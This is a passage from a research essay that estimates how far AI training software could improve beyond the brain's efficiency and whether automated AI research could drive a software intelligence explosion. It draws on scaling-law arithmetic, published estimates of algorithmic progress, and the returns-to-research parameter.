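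Davidson and Houlden have to interpret their 16 OOMs as upward room, and they do: the best possible software could do with 1e28 FLOP what the first automated researcher's software could do only with 1e44. Going 16 OOMs downward from 1e28 FLOP would leave 1e12, which an H100 performs in about a millisecond, and nobody thinks a human-level AI could learn everything it knows in that time. The upward claim is less absurd but close to untestable, and the number is meaningless if the older software could not reach that level at any scale.

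Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that such gains would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it had no examples of much larger gains over any period.

### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest factor in the table, up to 100,000, comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling rule to the brain. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 after studying how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. The study suggested using about 20 tokens for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 1e14 synapses (connections between neurons), and Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter. At one data point per second, a brain takes in about 1e9 data points in thirty years. By the Chinchilla rule, it should take in 2e15, two million times as many.

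DeepMind's researchers fitted a formula that shows what this would cost a language model:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is error that no model can avoid. With the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from having too little data. A much smaller network could reach the same error with somewhat more data, and the combination that takes the least training compute is about 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so this network needs about 1/47,000 as much as one with the brain's numbers, or 4.7 OOMs less. Tamay Besiroglu, who did the calculation for Davidson and Houlden, got 4.5.

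James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast in which he discusses it with Davidson, describes the ideal learner it implies as a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. The formula above gives a similar size, since a honeybee has around a billion synapses, but a shorter learning time of about 270 years at one data point per second. That is still hard to believe, because if the formula applied to people, they would be no better at learning than a language model with 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of training, which is smaller than the largest version of GPT-2.

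But the formula's constants describe how transformers learn from text. People evidently learn much more from a second of experience than a transformer learns from a token, and the more they learn per second, the less undertrained they are. To see how much this matters, we can suppose that a brain-like learner follows the same formula, except that each second of experience is worth many tokens and takes no more compute to process.

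| Tokens that one second is worth | Best number of connections | Best learning time | Compute saved compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million | 270 years | 4.7 OOMs |
| 1,000 | 70 billion | 240 years | 2.3 OOMs |
| 100,000 | 2.3 trillion | 170 years | 0.9 OOMs |

Davidson and Houlden's range, a factor of 10 to 100,000, is suitably cautious because it covers all three rows. But the top of the range is right only if a second of experience is worth about one token, and a person can read four words in a second. Nobody knows whether the formula has the right form for a brain, but even if it does, the lower half of the range looks more likely.

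Biology gives some reason to think that people would benefit from longer childhoods. An animal has to grow up and reproduce before something kills it, so evolution could not have produced a learning period of several centuries, however useful. Dropping the Chinchilla item altogether would lower the gains beyond the brain from 4–14 OOMs to 3–9, before any allowance for double counting. The case for more than ten OOMs of room therefore depends a good deal on Chinchilla, though the case for a few does not.

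### How much data people and AI need

People outperform current AI most clearly in data efficiency. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, would take in about 1.6 billion words by the age of thirty, or roughly two billion tokens. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens uses about 5,000 times as much language. Real people take in much less than this, so the true ratio is higher.

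Sensory data cannot explain the whole gap. People get far more raw data from sight, touch and movement than from words, but those who are blind from birth miss most of it and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else.

A large gap in data does not imply as large a gap in compute. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 6e12 FLOP for each training token, while a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s uses more than a hundred times as much for each second of experience. Training this model on ten trillion tokens would take 6e25 FLOP, so it would see 5,000 times as much language as a person but use only 60 times as much compute. While text was plentiful and chips were scarce, developers had good reason to accept poor data efficiency. A learner that needed a thousandth as much data but used a thousand times as much compute on each piece would not raise the software ceiling for compute,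 though it would be very valuable wherever data is scarce.

Yudkowsky has cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, as a sign of how far software can outdo people. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks a very fast takeoff is unlikely, replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. By his account, it had no advantage in data efficiency and could play so many games because Go is a tiny world that a small, fast network can model completely.

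More recent systems have not removed the gap. Although the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive because of it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Davidson calls today's algorithms very data hungry, but he expects AI to invent one that learns from far fewer examples once it is superhuman at AI research.

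Sceptics doubt that an AI could develop a general learning algorithm inside a data centre. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, discusses whether an AI could do this using synthetic data, which is data produced by AI. It quotes Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argues that an AI needs data to learn how to research new models. Separately, if nobody has recorded how a job is done, even a perfect learner has to go and find out. But human apprentices manage with a few years of practice, so this is a reason to expect delays in particular fields, and only weak evidence that algorithms have little room to improve.

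### Does a much better algorithm exist?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a much more efficient algorithm exists. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the brain has, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He guessed that an AI with the right algorithm could learn from scratch and run at human level on something like a single consumer graphics chip. He expected training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest runs that year took a few times 1e24 FLOP, so his estimate implies a few times 1e21. If he is right, an AI that would take 1e28 FLOP to train with other algorithms could be trained with over six orders of magnitude less compute, even without improving on the brain's algorithm.

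Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and learn nearly everything. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, which has changed little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet humans later used a cortex of the same design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains to be found.

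He thinks it would also be easy to improve. An engineer could add neurons, speed them up, copy the best learners and merge what the copies learned. He therefore expects 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive version and superintelligence, taking at most about two years.

Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He agrees that this kind of sudden breakthrough is rare but cites some inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compared the search to attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The long wait for a proof supports his point, but AI's role in it counts against his expectation that language models would help with the search for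 a new algorithm only as a search engine does.

Other critics think the cortex may do much the same thing as a transformer, perhaps more efficiently. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well. This could mean that all these designs are close to a limit, or just as easily that they share a flaw, since researchers train them all in much the same way.

Memory is a bigger problem for the estimate of one graphics chip. At one byte for each of 1e14 synapses, a brain's connections would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a consumer chip. For the estimate to hold, Byrnes would have to be right that software can do without most of those connections or store their information far more compactly. Even if he is wrong, an undiscovered algorithm could still be a hundred or a thousand times as efficient as current ones.

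The search for better designs is now well funded. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes people working on world models (which learn to predict how their surroundings change), pure reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and combinations of neural networks with explicit rules. The money shows that informed people think a better design is possible, though investors can sensibly bet on something they think will probably fail.

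Cannell takes nearly the opposite view of the brain. He argues that it is close to the Pareto frontier, where improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another. Evolution tested neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then rediscovered the same solutions. A radically better design would have to be fully general, far more efficient on current chips, and so well hidden that neither evolution nor AI researchers found it. Cannell thinks that is unlikely and that every year of smooth progress makes it less likely.

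He also draws on the history of video games. Each new generation of hardware made new software possible, and within a few years programmers had learned to get almost all of the hardware's potential performance. They reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and better programming could not make one run a modern game engine.

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's software was less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. One of his arguments is that a neuron can do only about a hundred steps in sequence each second, while a chip can do a billion. He reasons that a design free to use long sequences should achieve intelligence with fewer operations in total. Cannell replied that a processor doing one thing at a time wastes nearly all its circuitry. Modern chips are fast because they do many things at once, and the AI systems that work best on them are highly parallel, like the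 brain. Cannell's reply is a good account of how to use a chip fully, but it doesn't show that the most parallel method needs the fewest operations. Current reasoning models also benefit from working through a problem in a long sequence of steps.

The more general reply to Cannell is that a design can be as good as possible for an animal but far from the best possible for a data centre. A brain has to run on the power of a dim light bulb, fit through a birth canal and build itself out of living cells. An engineer who can use a million times as much power may find good designs that evolution could never have used. The blogger niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, pointed out that no plants grow in space, because evolution could not make rockets. Exact digital computation, which can carry out very long chains of reasoning without accumulating errors, is similarly rare in biology.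 niplav gave an 80% chance that the ceiling for cognitive algorithms is very far above humans, and hoped for large gains from combining exact digital computation with brain-like networks.

Both sides can cite examples from evolution. Cannell counters the giraffe's nerve with the vertebrate retina, which people often call a blunder because it seems to be inside out. He argues that it works at least as well as the alternative. But how well one organ works is little evidence about another, and neither example shows how many orders of magnitude a better learning algorithm might gain.

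Cannell's and Forethought's estimates are closer than they sound. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI on graphics chips would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP if developers could match the brain's efficiency. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 1e26 FLOP in about two days. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 1e28 FLOP to train, then by Cannell's figures its software will be two to four OOMs less efficient than the brain's, which is in the lower part of Davidson and Houlden's range. He also accepts that the brain is far too large for the data it gets, by the Chinchilla rule, and that a smaller, faster network might use the same compute better. He disagrees with them about how much could be gained beyond the brain's efficiency and whether many OOMs could arrive suddenly. Two to four OOMs of room would still give a fast takeoff two to four years' worth of progress,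 if AI could find the improvements within months.

### What mathematics can prove

For some problems, we can prove how close an algorithm is to the best possible. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer could not distinguish all the possible orders. Merge sort, an algorithm from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so even a superintelligent AI could not reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 3%.

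Such tight results are uncommon, and mathematicians have guessed wrong about where the limits are. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, heard the conjecture and within days found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps. For numbers with a million digits, later methods need thousands of times fewer steps than the school method.

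Matrix multiplication matters more here, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 1e12 multiplications by the method taught in school. Any method has to read the 1e8 entries of each matrix, so at most about four OOMs of improvement are possible. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that would use about a sixth as many multiplications for matrices of this size. Mathematicians have since found methods that are much better in theory, but niplav calls them "galactic" because they are faster only for matrices far larger than anyone will ever use. A gap between the best algorithm and the proven limit therefore doesn't guarantee improvements that AI can use.

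Even if we had a perfect method of matrix multiplication, we would know little about how far AI software could improve. A lower bound applies to one exactly defined problem, and developers can change the problem by accepting approximate answers, using smaller matrices, or finding a way of learning that needs fewer multiplications. A network could also do all its arithmetic optimally and still learn very inefficiently.

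The lower bounds on learning are loose. A token chosen from 65,536 possibilities carries at most 16 bits of information, so an AI that has to learn a billion bits of facts it could not have guessed must read at least about 60 million tokens. Developers use trillions, so the bound allows an improvement of more than four orders of magnitude in data. It doesn't show that any algorithm could achieve this, or how much compute the algorithm would need.

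The bound also depends on which facts the AI could have guessed. A learner that starts with the wrong assumptions about the world may need vastly more examples than one that starts with the right ones. If every possible world were equally likely, no learner would do better than any other on average, so how efficient learning can become depends partly on how regular the actual world is. People learn as quickly as they do because evolution built in assumptions that suit this world, and no theorem establishes how much better those assumptions could be.

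## How fast software has improved and where the gains came from

Theory puts no useful limit on how much AI software can improve, so many people argue from its history. They say that AI software has improved very fast, so it is unlikely to be close to the best possible. To judge this argument, we need to know how fast software has improved and which changes produced the gains, and both are hard to establish.

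### Measuring software progress

Software progress is usually measured by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. In a 2026 essay reviewing the evidence, Epoch AI calls the common term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Researchers have two main ways of estimating the rate. The simpler is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through the points. Aaron Scher did this for several levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The median rate across levels was 16× a year. After considering other studies too, Scher guessed about 20×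 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

This method fits each line to only a handful of models, so accidents of timing can largely determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The method also measures how little compute developers need to reach a level of performance that someone else has already reached, which Scher calls catch-up progress. They can often do this by training a small model on a larger one's answers, which doesn't help anyone go beyond the larger model. A commenter on Scher's post thought the result was too high even for catch-up progress, but that the older figure of 3× a year was too low.

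That older figure comes from the second method, which fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula for a model's error and let software make each parameter and each token of data more valuable every year:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

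Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Y is the number of years since the starting date. The rates at which software improves the use of parameters and data are a and b. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. On this basis, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

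This method uses far more data, but the answer depends on the form of the equation. Under the equation, every developer has equally good software on any given date, which is false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the method attributes some software gains to compute, and its estimate of software progress is too low. If the small models in the dataset are unusually well made, the estimate is too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than this method's estimate. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents α and β could change, and these fitted the data about as well. They therefore could not tell from the data whether algorithms had steadily improved or the way performance responds to compute had changed.

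Another difficulty is that models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, so no single test covers many years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI's summary gives a rate of about 6× a year. A different regression gave 20×, and drawing lines through individual capability levels gave 10×. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also fitted a statistical model in 2025 and got 3×.

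| Estimate | Stage of training | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| MIRI (Scher, 2025) | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around Scher's overall guess of 20× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× to 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 50× for the lower figure, 7× to 40× for the higher |
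| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates have such wide ranges that they hardly contradict one another. They are also less independent than they look, because the researchers all relied on the models that companies happened to release and, often, on guesses about the compute used to train them. One simple comparison supports a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculated that this implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

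None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. This could matter a lot, since the first reasoning models improved on some maths and science tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. But benchmarks probably inflate the estimates. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), companies pay for new training data that looks practically identical to popular tests. A model trained on this data can improve much more on those tests than at anything else.

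The rate of software improvement also affects the baseline of one OOM of effective compute a year. Leading developers' training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows about 13-fold, close to the baseline. If software improves 10× a year, effective compute grows 42-fold, or 1.6 OOMs. If the higher figure is right, a software gain of six OOMs equals fewer than four years of recent progress instead of six.

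### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

Researchers have separately measured the fall in the inference compute needed for a given level of performance, which determines how many more copies of an AI a developer can run on the same chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), used the prices of open models to estimate this fall for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that the compute required fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

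This is much slower than the thirteenfold yearly fall in the price of AI performance mentioned earlier, though that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. It also comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli therefore combined it with three estimates based on training and estimated about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

### Two ideas that pay off at scale

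GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have grown about a million times over that period. But the two models have broadly similar designs, and it is hard to see which changes could account for such a gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a tiny modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. A newer way of encoding word order had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the step that shapes each artificial neuron's output) had reduced it by a factor of 1.17. New schedules for adjusting the speed of learning during training made less than 5% difference.

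Even these small gains overlapped. Four of the changes made since 2017 should have given a combined gain of 3.43× if their separate effects multiplied, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33×. They suggest that components work best with others of their own generation. Combining the gains that inventors report for their own ideas can therefore overstate the total, especially since the researchers found that those reported gains were usually higher than other people's measurements.

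The larger gains appeared in experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs at several scales. Most developers used LSTMs for language before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3e16 FLOP.

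The researchers fitted a curve to each design, in which L is the error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

If we set the two errors equal, the LSTM's compute rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation whose advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

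The gain from the Chinchilla rule depends on how much compute is used for training. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study showed that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the earlier advice wasted almost no compute at 1e20 FLOP but nearly 90% of it at 2e23. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain from correcting the mistake at only 2× to 4× for leading models.

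The researchers extrapolated their results to the 2025 frontier, which they put at 2e23 FLOP, and estimated that all the changes together made training 21,400 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Of these 4.3 orders of magnitude, the transformer accounted for 2.9 and the Chinchilla rule for 1.0. Everything else added 0.4, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain was 6,930×, about a third of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically.

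These results mean that the measured rate of software progress depends on the design used as the baseline. If developers had invented nothing new after the mixture-of-experts transformer and had only trained larger versions each year, their software would still appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it would show no improvement, because its efficiency advantage would stay at a factor of two.

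Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the remaining changes would have raised efficiency only about threefold over the eight years.

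The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP for transformers and less than 1e17 for LSTMs, so the researchers had to extrapolate their curves by at least five orders of magnitude. A later version of the paper lowered the total for 2023 to 3,360×. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, that total would range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves held to their measured values at 1e16 FLOP. Without that constraint, it would range from 17× to over 2,000,000×.

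The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years finding the best settings for large transformers and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Similarly, SGD, an old training method, looked hopeless for transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Earlier studies mostly found that design changes make little difference to the exponents, although one on speech found a steeper curve for transformers.

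The gain from some algorithmic ideas seems to grow with compute, though how much it grows is less certain, and this may be true of more than two ideas. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain. Forethought points to later studies that put the gain at 7× for 1e22 FLOP and 20× for 1e20 FLOP. Their estimates differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for doing so.

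### Better data and smaller copies

Scale-dependent innovations do not explain all of the gains in software. Epoch AI notes that AI improved a great deal in the year before its essay, although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better training data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge likens this to preparing a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts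 from 2008, which the usual tests don't cover.

Millidge admitted that he offered little detailed evidence, and proposed training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose a typical open model design and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12× gain and better model designs gave a 3.7× gain.

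Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, rather than the 44× that would result if the two gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among the parts of a transformer. The 1.57× rate is well below every estimate in the table. The researchers who measured it suggest that their models were too small to benefit from many improvements, and they did not test synthetic data or data written by experts.

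They also doubt that the result applies to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training data carefully. A large model can absorb a great deal of mediocre text, and heavy filtering may leave so little that it has to train on the same material dozens of times. Forethought cites another study in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough compute. Small experiments may instead understate the gains from better designs, because many of those designs were meant to keep enormous training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

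Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce even bigger apparent gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the compute that BERT had taken to train. This apparent thirtyfold improvement leaves out the compute spent on BERT, which DistilBERT needed as its teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing ability, but it does not let a developer train a better leading model. In terms of the earlier distinction, it is evidence of room downward but almost no evidence of room upward. Distillation cannot explain all the estimates of fast progress, though, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains.

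In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, whose case for an undiscovered brain-like algorithm appeared above, tried to work out where the gains came from. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes most of the fall in inference compute to distillation.

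As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggested that hardware accounted for 6× of this, learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for particular chips for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these factors to fit the total, so his breakdown is only a possible one. If the hardware figure is right, software improved 100-fold, or about 1.9× a year.

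Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of improvement was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, slow connections between them may leave many idle. If engineers then restore the chips to their previous level of use, that is real progress, but a calculation that already includes the additional chips should not count it again. This kind of engineering also has a limit, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip. Byrnes stressed that he had no experience of training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it. Companies may also have unpublished methods that would support the higher figure.

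### Does fast progress mean a distant optimum?

Past progress proves that the old software was inefficient. If developers in 2023 needed 1/22,000 of the compute that 2012 methods would have required, the 2012 methods were at least 4.3 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. This doesn't prove that 2023 methods were also far below it.

A fast rate of improvement can be a misleading guide to later progress, as it was for linear programming, a technique for problems such as allocating goods to warehouses. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which successive versions of a leading program became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995. That is about 2.7× a year, the same rate they found for language models. From around 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made such programs only nine times as fast, or about 12% a year. On a harder class of problems the gain was 50-fold, or about 23% a year.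 At the earlier rate, the gain over that period would have been more than a hundred-million-fold.

The evidence doesn't fit well with a history of many separate ideas in which later ones helped about as much as earlier ones. Four well-known changes to the transformer together gave a 1.33× gain, and six years of better designs gave 3.7× in the experiment with old and new datasets. A long run of similarly useful ideas would have been better evidence of room for more progress, because it would be a surprising coincidence for them to run out just as AI reached human level. Byrnes concludes that researchers usually get close to the limit of an approach quickly, and that the big gains come from switching to a different one. He considers the history of language models only weak evidence for this.

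If most of the gains came from one or two ideas whose benefits grow with scale, there is no trend to extend, because two discoveries in a decade are little evidence of when the next will arrive or how much it will help. But they show that a popular design can be much further from the best possible than small experiments suggest. For example, if a new design matched the transformer at 1e20 FLOP and then pulled ahead as quickly as the transformer pulled ahead of the LSTM, it would be more than a thousand times as efficient at 1e28 FLOP. Researchers who tested it at 1e20 would see no benefit. Forethought therefore thinks that scale-dependence could raise or lower estimates of future progress. It lowers the rate we should infer for a period with no growth in compute, but it also makes the past a poorer guide to what large training runs could reveal.

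Gains from better data show that developers used to train on bad material. Repeatedly filtering the same web pages must eventually stop helping. Synthetic data and new data from experts could continue to help for much longer, but neither is evidence of how efficiently the best algorithm could learn. If most past gains came from data, that suggests, if anything, that algorithms still have room to improve. Developers pay experts to write examples for one skill after another, which Millidge takes as a sign that current models lack some essential part of learning. If learning algorithms have changed little since 2018, most of the gap in data efficiency between them and people should remain. That would be a reason to think algorithms could improve a great deal, but the pace of recent progress would then be very weak evidence of how quickly they could do so.

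## Whether software progress can sustain itself on fixed hardware

Even if the ceiling on AI software is very high, AI may approach it slowly. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. On fixed hardware, progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than improvements get harder to find. If better software alone keeps progress speeding up, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

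Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated the possible outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

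Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four finish the third in just over a month, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Any number of doublings would then take less than eight months in total (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ...). Software in the toy model would become infinitely efficient by then, though real software would reach its ceiling first. Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

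### Deriving the threshold

The toy model leaves out duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time often try the same ideas, and some have to wait for others' results, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. Economists combine this effect with diminishing returns in a growth equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other things. In slightly different notation, it is

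(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, R is the current research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of S. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β captures diminishing returns. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces about 30% slower growth each time software efficiency doubles.

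Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to

S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to software research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1, where software grows at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while λ affects how quickly it does so.

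We can estimate r from a period when people did the research. If software grew at a steady rate, the left side of the equation was constant, so R^λ must have risen exactly as fast as S^β. It follows that

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Either yearly research or the total done so far can serve as the measure of effort, because both grow at the same rate under steady growth.

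### Estimates from past research

For AI, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on an estimate by Epoch AI that compared gains in image recognition with the number of researchers in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers instead and also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval.

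| Source | What they compared | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | US economic productivity and the number of researchers, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish and the work on improving it | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Training efficiency in image recognition and the number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency in image recognition and the number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
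| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency of language models and the number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency of language models and OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | |

Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of the central estimates for software are above 1, but chess is an exception, and it has some of the best data on progress. Chess ratings record progress continuously, and Erdil and colleagues treated a gain of about 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume steady progress. However, AI research is much broader than chess, so the lower chess estimate may not apply to it.

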